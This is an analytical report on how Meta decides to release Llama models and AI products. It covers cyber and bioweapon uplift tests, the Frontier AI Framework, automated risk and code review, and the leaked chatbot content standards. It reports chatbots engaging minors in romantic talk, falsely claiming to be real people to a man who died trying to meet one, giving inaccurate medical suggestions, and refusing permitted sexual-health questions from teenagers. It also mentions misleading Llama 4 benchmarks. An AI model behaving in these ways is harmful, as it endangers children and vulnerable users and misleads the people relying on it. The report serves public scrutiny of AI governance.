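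The study also measured planning on paper, not laboratory work, which may be the harder part of making a weapon. On the other hand, a fair test of an open-weight release should include an attempt to train away the model's refusals first, and the account doesn't mention one.

Some other cyber tests involved no people. Meta had the models attack a vulnerable machine on their own, 20 times with the 70B model and 23 times with the 405B. They could find open ports but never broke in. In a test of spear phishing (deceptive messages written for a particular victim), one copy of Llama 3 70B played the victim and another judged the outcome. The judge rated 24% of the 70B model's attempts successful and 14% of the 405B's. The test is easy to repeat, but a Llama model and a person may not be fooled by the same messages, and the attacker, victim and judge were all Meta's own models.

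With Llama 3, Meta also released Llama Guard 3, a filter that checks prompts and answers. It cut violations by 65% on average across Meta's benchmarks. Meta encouraged developers to use it, but anyone who downloaded the weights could leave it out. The remaining risk of an open model therefore depends partly on whether developers use the safeguards Meta offers.

The results of both uplift studies are out of date, since they describe models from 2024. By 2026, Meta had rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological threats before safeguards. The studies are still evidence that Meta's researchers, with outside help, assessed a catastrophic risk and stated a conclusion about release. But the paper's account of the studies doesn't name the person or committee that received this conclusion and acted on it.

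### The Kadrey filings concern training data

One internal document shows a Llama decision going up to Zuckerberg, but it concerns training data rather than a release. In unredacted filings made public in January 2025, the writers suing Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* alleged that Zuckerberg had approved the use of LibGen, a "shadow library" of millions of pirated books, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025).

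Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Gave Meta's Llama Team the OK To Train* quotes TechCrunch's report on the filings, in which the authors' lawyers cited a memo to Meta's AI decision-makers. According to the memo, the AI team had approval to use LibGen for training after "escalation to MZ", evidently Zuckerberg. Employees had called LibGen a "data set we know to be pirated" and warned that using it could weaken Meta's position in negotiations with regulators. According to the lawyers' summary of Meta's testimony, Zuckerberg cleared LibGen for at least one Llama model despite concerns among the company's AI executives.

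The lawyers picked the passages that helped their case, and their summary of the testimony may leave out context. Their direct quotes from the memo are stronger evidence.

The LibGen evidence concerns the choice of training data, though much commentary treats it as proof that Zuckerberg personally approves Llama models. Staff choose training data before a model exists, and the main question about LibGen was copyright. A release decision comes after training and depends on what the finished model can do. An executive could approve the data and later refuse to publish the weights, or publish them without knowing about the data. None of the quoted passages deals with the safety tests for a release.

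The memo does support the other accounts of how Meta settled disputes about Llama. Before the first LLaMA release, Zuckerberg overruled objections from lawyers and policy staff. He also ended the deadlock over Llama 2. When LibGen was in dispute, staff again took the question to him. He would probably have settled a serious dispute over the safety of a release too, though no public filing or interview describes one that depended on test results.

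A judge has since ruled that training Llama on the authors' works was fair use. In July 2026 the judge decided that the authors would have to wait to appeal, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), a page that follows the case. Neither ruling changes what the memo shows about who made the choice.

### The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

Meta adopted the first version of its safety framework on 3 February 2025. Until then, outsiders had to reconstruct the approval process from interviews and research papers. In the framework, Meta described it in three stages:

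1. **Anticipate.** Staff discuss what they plan to build and choose a "reference class" of comparable models, both Meta's own and its competitors'. If they expect the new model to go well beyond anything available, they work out in advance how people could use it to cause a catastrophe.
2. **Evaluate and mitigate.** They test the model during development and add safeguards. There is no fixed list of tests. A model that becomes good at coding, for example, would normally get tests for cyberattacks. The tests also depend on whether Meta plans to keep the model internal, share it with a few partners or release it fully.
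3. **Decide.** The relevant research or product teams review the residual risk, with reviewers from other disciplines "as needed". A "leadership team" then asks for more tests or information, requires more safeguards, or approves the release.

The framework lists outright refusal in its table of risk levels, but not among the leadership team's options in the third stage. The table assigns a measure to each level, and the levels depend on how much the model would help someone carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios.

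| Risk level | What the model would do | Measure | Access and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, with a risk that Meta cannot mitigate | Stop development | A small number of experts, with protection against hacking and theft |
| High | Provide significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it | Do not release; add safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team, with protection against hacking and theft |
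| Moderate | Provide no significant uplift | Release, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the type of release | Depends on the type of release |

A model "uniquely enables" a scenario if the scenario would not happen without that model. If a competitor's model could help the same attacker just as much, Meta's model would arguably not meet this standard, however dangerous it was. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta added loss of control in the 2026 version.

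In practice, most decisions would depend on whether the uplift was "significant", which separates high risk from moderate. Meta admitted in a footnote that the science was not good enough to measure uplift definitively in numbers. Experts would weigh the evidence, and "senior-level decision-makers" would approve the final assessment. This gives the decision-makers a good deal of power over the release. If they call the uplift insignificant, the model counts as moderate risk and the leadership team may release it; otherwise, Meta has to hold it back until safeguards reduce the risk.

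Executives could disagree about the hypothetical result above, in which the control teams scored 50 points and the teams with the model scored 58. One might consider eight points trivial on a written exercise, while another might point to the upper end of the interval and ask for a larger study. The framework does not settle who is right, or specify whether the people who judge uplift also sit on the leadership team. If they do, the same executives judge the danger and decide whether to launch.

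The critical level leaves room for judgement too. When a model appears to enable a scenario, Meta pauses development and checks whether an attacker would still face other obstacles to causing the catastrophe. If it finds any, it adds them to the framework as new scenarios and assesses the model again, which may lower its rating to high. This is reasonable, since someone with a perfect plan for a weapon may still be unable to build it. But it also lets Meta change the threshold after a model has crossed it, and the framework doesn't require any outside body to agree.

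For models below the critical level, Meta also promised to consider both benefits and risks. It acknowledged that both are hard to quantify and that the judgement is partly subjective. Many release decisions at any company would be partly subjective, and admitting this is more honest than inventing a precise score. But it matters more who decides when the judgement is subjective, because another group could apply the same text and reach a different answer.

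### Llama 4, April 2025

Llama 4 was the first generation Meta released after adopting the framework. Two models, Scout and Maverick, came out on 5 April 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Llama (language model)*. Al-Dahle still led the generative AI organization behind Llama.

It is unclear whether the framework applied to the Llama 4 models. In the section on scope, Meta said it related to forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The appendix defines frontier AI more narrowly, as models that exceed those capabilities. A Llama 4 model that only equalled its best rivals would meet the first definition but not the second, and a weaker one would meet neither.

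Outsiders could not rely on the published test scores for Llama 4. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun admitted in an interview as he left Meta that the model's benchmarks had been misleading. Windows Central adds that he blamed the model's poor reception on pressure from Zuckerberg to develop AI too fast. These benchmarks measure general ability and don't measure whether the safety tests were sound. They still matter for the framework, because Meta uses a model's performance to choose its reference class and decide which dangers need closer testing.

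If the framework applied and Meta followed it, Meta must have judged Scout and Maverick to be moderate risk once safeguards were in place, because the framework bars the release of models rated high or critical. This is an inference from the rules, and outsiders cannot tell from the release whether anyone did the assessment.

Meta had not committed to publishing any model's risk level or the names of those who approved it. Under "transparency" in the framework, Meta promised only to continue sharing "relevant information", for instance in model cards and research papers. A Llama 4 model card could have left out the risk level and the approvers' names and still complied with the framework. To check whether Meta was following the framework, outsiders needed at least a stated risk level and the evidence for it, which was more than Meta had promised.

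The best clue to who held authority over the Llama 4 generation is a report about Behemoth, a larger model that Meta finished training but delayed because it performed poorly in internal tests. In July 2025, leading members of Meta's new superintelligence lab discussed dropping Behemoth and developing a closed model instead, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times. Zuckerberg would have had to approve any such change. A Meta spokesperson said the company still planned to release leading open models and had never released everything it developed.

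Two years after the argument over Llama 2, the chief executive apparently still decided whether models would be open or closed. That doesn't prove he approved Scout and Maverick. He may have left individual releases to the leadership team in the framework, or he may have been on it. Meta also reportedly held back Behemoth over its quality rather than its danger, so the delay is little evidence of whether the safety procedure could stop a release.

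### The May 2025 split

In late May 2025, less than two months after the Llama 4 launch, Meta split its generative AI organization in two. Cox announced the change in a memo that Axios saw and reported in *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*. Connor Hayes would lead an AI products team, responsible for the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel would jointly lead AGI Foundations, named for artificial general intelligence (a system with roughly human abilities in all areas). This unit took over the Llama models and work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. FAIR stayed separate, except for one multimedia team that moved to AGI Foundations.

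Meta wanted smaller teams that could release products faster. Cox wrote that the structure would give each organization more ownership while "minimizing (but making explicit) team dependencies". No executives left and nobody lost a job. The company had reshuffled its AI teams in 2023, also to move faster.

The split could have helped the reviewers of the underlying models, because the people who built Llama no longer ran the assistant. A tester in AGI Foundations who wanted another month would not be delaying her own boss's product. But she would still delay Hayes's team, which depended on the model, and a structure designed to minimize dependencies gives a product team less reason to wait for another unit's tests.

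Axios' account of the memo doesn't mention safety testers or which unit they joined. Most members of the old Responsible AI team had moved into the generative AI organization in 2023, so those still there presumably had to be split between the two new units or assigned to one. The framework, then almost four months old, left the review of residual risk to the "relevant research and/or product teams". For Llama, those teams had belonged to one organization, but now they had separate leaders who could disagree about whether a model was ready.

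## The 2025 plan to automate product risk reviews

While Meta was reorganizing the teams behind Llama in spring 2025, it was changing Risk Review, its check on new products and features. Under the plan, product teams would approve most of their own launches once an automated system had identified the risks they needed to address. Meta denied that AI would make the decisions but confirmed much of the rest.

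### How reviews worked before

People used to do almost all the reviewing, and launches required their approval. The NPR report that made the plan widely known, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), describes teams of assessors who asked whether a feature might violate users' privacy, harm minors or help spread misleading and toxic content.

Meta's older page about the program listed eight principles for the privacy part of this work, including keeping data only as long as the company needed it and identifying and reducing risks to vulnerable groups. These principles are broad, so reviewers have to use their judgment. For example, if a fitness feature records where people run, a reviewer has to decide whether Meta still needs last year's routes.

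Meta was then reviewing about 1,400 products, features and data practices a month. It had already automated some of the work by reusing decisions from past reviews of similar projects and using software for part of the technical review. The 2025 plan called for much more automation.

Before the plan, Meta had also given product teams the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release a product, according to an internal post described in The Information's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases*. Privacy teams would have less authority to delay releases. Executives had complained that privacy reviews slowed launches. EMARKETER, a market research firm, dates the article to February 2025.

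The post therefore moved release authority towards the product teams, a change Meta could have made without automating anything.

### The new process

Protti, who runs Risk Review, wrote in March 2025 on Workplace, Meta's internal communications tool, that the company was "empowering product teams". An employee told NPR that the rollout sped up through April and May. Allyn and Bond published their report on 31 May. They took most of the steps below from an internal slide, and Meta mentioned the audits in its reply to them.

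1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases the team receives an "instant decision", which identifies areas of risk and lists the requirements the project has to meet.
3. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met the requirements.
4. Human reviewers examine the project if it involves new risks or if the team wants more feedback. They no longer do so by default.
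5. Meta audits automated decisions on projects that no human assessed.

Suppose a team is building a feature that groups a user's photos by location. If the team reports that the feature uses location data, the system might require the team to ask the user's permission and to delete the groupings on request. But an engineer who thinks of location tags as part of the photo might answer in good faith that it doesn't, and the system would leave out those requirements. The team would then check its work against an incomplete list and find nothing wrong. A human reviewer looking at the design might have asked where the place names came from.

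Catching such a mistake depends partly on who decides that a project needs human review. According to Allyn and Bond, the product teams decide. Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, more reassuringly, that the automated review sends people the issues it flags and anything it doesn't cover. Meta may well use both routes. Neither helps much with the photo feature, because the engineers don't know they have a problem and the system receives only their answers.

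Krieger, the former head of the Responsible Innovation team, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't primarily evaluate them on privacy. In his experience, some self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. He agreed that automation could streamline the reviews, but expected their quality to suffer if Meta pushed it too far.

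Meta partly contradicts him on its privacy pages, where it describes privacy as a core component of performance evaluation for its engineering teams. An engineer can be evaluated on both privacy and speed, but her manager notices a late launch immediately and may not learn of a privacy problem until long after the evaluation, if ever.

In Allyn and Bond's account of Protti's explanation, the 90% figure covers both automation and giving product teams more say over the risks of their updates, which he said would "simplify decision-making". It is a planning figure and an upper limit, and Meta has not published how many reviews it went on to automate.

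Users in the European Union were a partial exception. According to an internal announcement, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep responsibility for decisions and oversight covering products and user data in the EU. The EU regulates large platforms more strictly, notably through its Digital Services Act. The exception might also protect people elsewhere if staff in Ireland force a change to a feature that Meta then launches everywhere. But Meta could instead launch the feature in other countries first.

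### Was AI making the decisions?

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". But according to the internal documents, Meta was considering automated reviews for AI safety, youth risk and integrity, a category that includes violent content and falsehoods.

These two claims are compatible, because a decision in a sensitive area such as youth risk can still be low-risk. Changing the colour of a button on a teenager's settings page, for example, is a youth matter but almost certainly low-risk. Meta could automate easy decisions like this in every sensitive area and leave the hard ones to people. The documents also described what Meta was considering, which it may not have carried out in full.

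Still, Sherman confirmed in a video interview, *Meta's risk evolution* (2025), which the IAPP published on 10 June, that the plan included the sensitive areas. The new process would apply at first to privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security, and he expected it to expand to accessibility and intellectual property. "AI governance" probably meant the rules for AI features in Meta's products, not the model risk assessment.

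Meta's claim that it automates only low-risk decisions depends on who decides which ones are low-risk. If the system classifies them from the questionnaire, then Meta is automating the decisions its own system has labelled low-risk, which would have included the photo feature.

Sherman also said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He explained that the company had looked at the decisions it was already making, worked out which parts it could write down ahead of time, and had a system apply them. The software then applies each human decision to thousands of projects. His example was a set of data deletion rules written by humans.

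This description is fair for a deletion rule, because a product either deletes the data in time or doesn't, and nobody needs to debate that for each launch. It works less well for a question such as whether a feature will encourage adults to contact children they don't know. People can write that question in advance, but the answer depends on the details of each feature. If an AI system answers it and the team launches based on that answer, AI has made a risk decision in the ordinary sense. Sherman said that Meta was automating areas that didn't need a "nuanced discussion", which would exclude this kind of question. Outsiders don't know how well the system keeps to that limit.

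In the IAPP's paraphrase, the hypothetical product Sherman described went through the automated rules "before reaching a final human review". But Meta had told NPR that it audited automated decisions on projects that humans did not assess, so some projects evidently had no final human review. Sherman may not have meant that every launch had one.

Most of what the two sides said can therefore be true at once:

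- Meta's staff write the rules.
- Software applies them to most projects immediately.
- Product teams confirm that they have complied.
- Specialists handle the exceptions.
- Meta audits some of the remaining decisions.

Sherman's claim that humans are in control is true of the rules, but probably not of every launch, if "in control" means that someone outside the product team looked at it.

### Meta's account in March 2026

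About a year after his internal post, Protti publicly described the program in terms closer to NPR's than to Sherman's. He wrote that Meta's goal was a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". The 2025 slide had included the same point about human review. Protti may partly have meant paperwork by "manual processes", since he complained that experts used to spend hours gathering information and completing intake forms.

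AI can now also fill in key documents before a review, and it scans product proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In the 2025 version, people still had to describe their projects themselves. If AI drafts the description and another automated step assesses it, the team has to catch any mistake in the draft. But software that reads the proposal or the code might spot the location tags that an engineer forgot to mention.

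The early warning is an advantage over the old process. A team that learns in its first week that users must be able to delete their data can design for it, instead of having to make expensive changes when a reviewer raises the matter just before launch. Meta also continuously checks the technical solutions that teams use to meet its requirements, so it may notice if a protection stops working after launch.

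Protti did not say how many of the AI's first passes the experts check. They seem more likely to check a sample than every result, given the number of reviews and that manual work is supposed to be the fallback. If so, most launches go ahead on the AI's first pass, and Sherman's statement about AI and risk decisions would be harder to defend than it was in June 2025. If the experts do check every result, Meta has kept human review and made it faster.

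### Arguments over the plan

Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade and now runs the consulting firm Anchor Change, told NPR that a company hoping to be both fast and careful can't rely on people alone, since there is a limit to how much they can review in the time available. In her view, automated systems could also save reviewers from duplicating each other's work, though people had to check the systems.

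The volume of reviews gives her argument some support. Meta completes 1,800 a month, or more than 80 every working day, and many of them must concern small changes that raise the same few issues. Specialists who no longer repeat the same advice about data deletion have more time to review a new kind of AI product. But this only works if Meta keeps the specialists, and it cut jobs in its risk organization that October.

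A former Meta executive, who spoke to NPR anonymously, worried about losing "scrutiny and opposition". A list of requirements can replace some of the scrutiny, but when a product team receives an instant decision in its favour, there is no reviewer to oppose it. A reviewer can tell a product manager that a feature is a bad idea even if it breaks no rule, and can keep objecting until someone more senior settles the matter. Under the old Privacy Review, such disputes could go all the way to the chief executive.

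In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), writing for the American privacy group EPIC, describe AI as a tool that finds and repeats patterns. They argue that an AI reviewer trained on Meta's past approvals would learn to approve whatever Meta used to approve, including products that went on to harm people. They also argue that it would miss new risks, and that finding those is a major purpose of a risk assessment.

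The point about past approvals is a good one, especially as Meta had already been reusing decisions from earlier reviews. It applies less to new rules that people write, though they can repeat old mistakes in those too. The claim that AI cannot identify new risks is too sweeping, because a language model can suggest ways to misuse a feature it has never encountered, and some of these will be good. Nobody outside Meta knows how often the company's system does this, or whether anyone has to act on the suggestions.

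In response to critics, a Meta spokesperson also told TechCrunch that the company had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy program, according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec* (2025). Most of that spending predates the new process, and it doesn't show whether the process works.

### The British regulator

The plan caused particular alarm in Britain, which is outside the EU and so was not covered by the European exception that NPR reported. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Charities speak out against Meta's plans to automate risk assessments* describes a letter from 24 organizations and online safety experts to the head of Ofcom, the communications regulator. The signatories urged Ofcom to declare the plan incompatible with the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess risks to their users. The foundation's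 chief executive, Andy Burrows, said human experts should oversee these assessments.

*Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern* (Figueiredo, 2025) reported that Meta again denied using AI to make decisions about risk on 9 June 2025. Ofcom said it was reviewing the letter and pointed out that the staff who completed, reviewed and approved a risk assessment must sign it. According to MLex's *Platforms can use AI in risk assessments if humans are in charge*, Ofcom officials said that platforms could use AI to help complete the assessments as long as humans remained accountable.

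Meta's internal product reviews are not necessarily risk assessments under the Act, so the signature rule may not apply to most instant decisions. The rule would still be a useful test for them. The product team could sign as the people who completed the review, and perhaps as those who approved the launch, but it is hard to see who would sign as the reviewer.

### How many mistakes would an audit find?

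Meta's main public assurance about projects that no human assesses is that it audits the automated decisions. An example with invented numbers shows how much such an audit can do. Suppose Meta carries out 20,000 reviews a year and automates 90% of them, or 18,000. If 1% of the automated decisions clear a project that a competent reviewer would have stopped or changed, the system makes 180 such errors a year.

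Now suppose auditors pick 5% of the automated decisions at random, or 900, and recognize every error they see. They will find about 9 of the 180 errors, and the other 171 projects will reach users without anyone noticing. The result changes with the error rate and the size of the audit:

| Error rate (invented) | Errors in 18,000 decisions | Found by a 5% audit | Found by a 20% audit |
|---|---|---|---|
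| 0.1% | 18 | about 1 | about 4 |
| 1% | 180 | 9 | 36 |
| 5% | 900 | 45 | 180 |

A random audit of 5% of decisions would catch about 5% of the errors. To catch half the errors, Meta would have to re-examine half the decisions, which would defeat much of the purpose of automating them. Auditors also miss errors, and if they recognized only half of those in their sample, the 5% audit would find four or five instead of nine.

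A random audit can estimate the error rate. Nine errors in 900 decisions suggest a rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.9%, or about 90 to 340 errors over the whole year. Meta can judge from that range whether the problem is small or large, and auditors can trace each error back to the rule or question that caused it. Correcting one bad question might prevent dozens of errors the following year.

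Auditors can also find more errors by looking where errors are likely. Suppose 2,000 of the 18,000 decisions concern teenagers or new AI features, and these include 120 of the 180 errors. If the auditors took all 900 cases from this group, they would find about 54 errors instead of 9. But they would learn nothing about the other 16,000 decisions, so a sensible company would also check a smaller random sample.

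None of this shows that automated review is worse than human review, because people make mistakes too. If human reviewers wrongly cleared 2% of the same 18,000 projects, they would make 360 errors, twice as many as the hypothetical system. The count also doesn't reflect how serious each error is. A hundred missing cookie notices may matter less than one feature that shows a child's location to strangers.

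### Evidence from automated code review

Meta has published results for a different automated check, which covers changes to its code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review; a "diff" is Meta's word for a code change). A colleague normally reads an engineer's change before it becomes part of the company's software, but AI coding tools have made this difficult to keep up. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% and the changes people submitted roughly doubled in size, while the share that colleagues reviewed within 24 hours fell.

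RADAR approves some of these changes without human review. It first excludes some code, such as open-source code and code that needs additional reviews. A machine learning model then gives each remaining change a risk score. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) explains how Meta developed this score from past changes that had caused severe faults. Meta aimed to catch a large share of the faults by holding back a much smaller share of changes.

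The cut-off depends on who wrote the change. By default, a change by a person has to be among the safest 5%. A change by an AI tool usually has to be among the safest 20%. This loosens to the safest 50% if that type of task has a good record, including no production incidents in the previous 60 days. Finally, a language model reads the code. It must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher, and any sign of danger, such as a security hole, sends the change to a human.

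Some automated edits skip both the risk score and the language model. These edits are mechanical and follow a fixed procedure, so people vet the procedure once and then let it run. This is the part of RADAR that most resembles Sherman's description of Risk Review.

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to the codebase. Engineers later undid RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and the rate of production incidents, which are failures in live systems, was one fiftieth as high. RADAR was also faster. Adams and colleagues write that it cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", which can't be literally true because a 100% cut would bring the time to zero. They presumably mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

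The incident rate doesn't by itself show that automated review works well, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give the example of a version of the risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100,000 changes caused 100 incidents, the 10,000 flagged changes would cause 60, a rate of 0.6%, and the other 90,000 would cause 40, a rate of about 0.04%. The low-risk group would have less than a thirteenth of the flagged group's incident rate even if both had received the same review.

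RADAR's selection is often stricter than this, so it could explain a large part of the gap, though the published figures don't show how much. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that unobserved differences may have affected the results. Meta could isolate the effect of the review by sending a random half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers instead. If both halves caused equally few incidents, that would be good evidence that the human reviewers were adding little.

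A smaller problem is that the rates cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not land itself, some of which people may have approved later. Meta also relaxed one cut-off from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The researchers report that safety did not get worse, but they give only one overall rate, not separate rates for before and after the change in cut-off.

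The study still supports a modest version of Meta's argument. The company identified hundreds of thousands of code changes that rarely caused incidents, and there was no obvious surge in failures when software approved most of them. Experts who examined the incidents that did occur apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

Risk Review is a harder case because nobody can score its risks in the same way. When a code change goes wrong, something usually breaks, monitoring detects it and engineers trace the cause. Meta can train a model on thousands of such cases. A feature that makes teenagers anxious, or exposes something private about a few users, may cause harm for months without triggering an alert. Engineers can undo most bad code, but they can't undo the exposure of private information once strangers have read it.

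The two reviews also have different purposes. Code review mostly checks whether software works as its developers intended, whereas Risk Review should assess whether the intention was a good one. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji mention a public feed in the Meta AI app that showed people's questions to the chatbot, including questions about a skin rash and legal cases. Many of these users did not realize that others could read their questions. The code behind such a feed could work as intended and pass every check in RADAR. It is not public whether the feed went through the new or the old Risk Review.

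Meta does not appear to have published an error rate for Risk Review. Protti wrote in 2026 that the program works "faster and more accurately" and produces "dramatically better outcomes", but gave no figures for either claim. Meta's privacy update includes the number of reviews, but not the share that AI handles, the share that auditors re-examine, or how often auditors overturn a decision. Some of these figures may well exist inside the company, which has an internal audit department and a board committee that is briefed on the privacy program at least once a quarter. Meta also has not published the error rate of the human reviewers who did the work before 2025, which a fair comparison would need.

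## The chatbot content rules that human reviewers approved

In August 2025, less than three months after NPR's report on the automation plan, Reuters revealed that staff from several Meta departments had approved rules under which chatbots could flirt with children. Much of the criticism of the plan had relied on the assumption that human reviewers would catch what software missed.

### What the document governed

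The rules came from "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. They covered the Meta AI assistant and the other chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Global News' reprint of the Reuters investigation. Meta's staff and contractors used the standards to decide which responses were acceptable when building and training these products.

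The drafters set a low bar for "acceptable" responses, noting that those they allowed were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A contractor who found a response distasteful would presumably still have had to pass it if the standards permitted it. A sentence in this document could therefore have a much more direct effect on what a chatbot learned to say than a principle on Meta's website.

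The standards expressly permitted "romantic or sensual" conversation with minors and let a chatbot comment on a child's attractiveness, but they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The document also included sample dialogue for romantic role play with a minor, according to a second Reuters story, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025). Meta offered the chatbots to users aged 13 and older.

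In one unrelated example, the drafters explained that a chatbot could recommend healing crystals for advanced colon cancer because "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". In that example, at least, they seem to have accepted anything that no existing policy banned. Reviewers who worked the same way would have checked each example against Meta's other rules without asking whether a chatbot ought to say it.

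They would also have had trouble noticing what the rules left out. Horwitz found no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. His story was about a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man who died after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was real.

### Who signed off

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and did not dispute this list in its published replies to Reuters, so the evidence that people in these departments signed off is strong.

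Much less is known about what their approval involved. The press accounts don't include the individuals' names or when they approved the rules. Each department may have read all 200 pages or only the parts that concerned it. It is also unclear whether Meta's child safety specialists had a vote, and whether any former Responsible AI staff, most of whom had moved to the generative AI group, worked on the standards.

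This approval also differed from both of Meta's review processes because it set rules for a family of chatbots instead of clearing a single product or model. Meta may also have put the chatbots through Risk Review, but the accounts of the standards don't mention it.

Meta's lawyers and policy staff objected before the first LLaMA release, and Zuckerberg overruled them. People from the same two departments were listed as approvers of the chatbot content standards.

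### Meta's explanation and the revised rules

Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them in early August. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He also admitted the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. Stone said Meta had not changed other passages that Reuters had questioned, and the company declined to provide the revised document.

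Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that a Meta representative also described the passages as hypotheticals rather than actual policy. But people were using the document to build and train chatbots. A hypothetical example marked "acceptable" would have served as policy for a contractor deciding whether a response was acceptable.

Stone's explanation is more plausible, since a long document can easily contradict a company's other rules, but it still reflects badly on the approval process. If the passages broke Meta's policies, then lawyers, policy staff and an ethicist had all approved a document that violated them, and the company corrected it only after a reporter asked. Stone did not explain how the error got into the document.

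By late September, contractors were working from new guidelines. These bar romantic role play if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*. UNN's *Meta is developing new AI rules concerning sensitive topics related to children* adds that a chatbot may still write a non-sensual love story like *Romeo and Juliet*. Both articles summarize a Business Insider report on the leaked guidelines. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* describes a related change, in which the chatbots stopped discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers.

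A further leak suggests that Meta may have overcorrected. Mother Jones' *Leaked docs reveal Meta's crackdown on access to abortion info* (2026) reports that since September 2025 the rules for under-18s have prohibited both sensual content and advice or opinion on sexual health, including contraception and consent. Meta replied that its chatbots still give teenagers factual information on the subject. When the magazine's reporter posed as a young user, the chatbot refused to answer some questions that the written rules allowed. At other times it began answers that the rules prohibited and then erased them. Someone therefore has to check that the chatbot follows the rules after they are approved.

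None of these reports identifies who approved the new rules.

### What the senators asked

The day after the Reuters report, Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation into who had approved the rules and how long they had applied. In a letter to Zuckerberg, published in his office's *Kids Deserve Protection* (2025), he demanded all draft, edited and final versions of the standards by 19 September. He also wanted Meta's safety reviews on the subject, anything it had prepared for senior leaders, and records of who had decided to remove the passages, when and why.

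The drafts could be particularly useful because the published excerpts show only what survived the review. Outsiders can't tell from the excerpts whether the approvers removed worse examples or changed nothing. An edited draft might also show that someone objected to the passages on children and was overruled.

Other senators wrote on 19 August to ask how Meta had developed its policies on minors and chatbots, according to Senator Bennet's office. In the letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2025), they also pointed to Meta's financial incentive to keep users talking.

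In September, Markey (2025), another senator, asked Meta how it had produced and approved the document and, separately, how it added and approved the examples. The distinction matters for Stone's explanation because the approvers may never have seen the worst examples if staff could add them after the departments had approved the general rules. Meta can't use that excuse if each new example needed the same approvals. Markey also asked whether Meta's red teamers had access to the standards. A tester who treated them as the definition of good behaviour would have had no reason to report a chatbot for flirting with a child.

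Meta missed Hawley's deadline. It later told Business Insider that it had sent a first batch of documents after fixing a technical problem and would send more, according to UNN. Meta does not appear to have published those documents or a reply to Markey. That September, the FTC also ordered Meta and other chatbot makers to explain how they develop and manage their products and protect children, but the order doesn't necessarily make their answers public.

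### The New Mexico filing

In 2023, before most of these chatbots existed, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over child sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram. His office obtained internal company emails and messages, some of which became public in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes their contents.

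The messages concern companion chatbots, which Meta released in early 2024. They show how Meta handled disputes over what the companions could do, but the parts Reuters described don't establish who approved the content standards.

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic companions portrayed as under 18. He did not consider such a product "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it. The following month an employee reported that Zuckerberg also opposed these companions and wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers. The safety staff therefore seem to have got the decision they wanted on under-18 companions.

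They had less success on other issues. According to the summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". The same exchange mentioned work on romance chatbots that would be open to users under 18.

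Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, also thought the company's approach to sexualized companions was unwise. In an undated email quoted by Reuters, he asked whether Meta really wanted its products "to be known for" sexual interactions with teenagers. If Meta approved the content standards before he left, his policy staff helped approve the kind of rules he argued against.

The filing includes no messages written by Zuckerberg. The line about a "Mark decision" is one employee's account of what managers said he had decided, and managers sometimes invoke a chief executive to end an argument. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and pointed out that even the selected documents show Zuckerberg wanted explicit chatbots kept from younger users.

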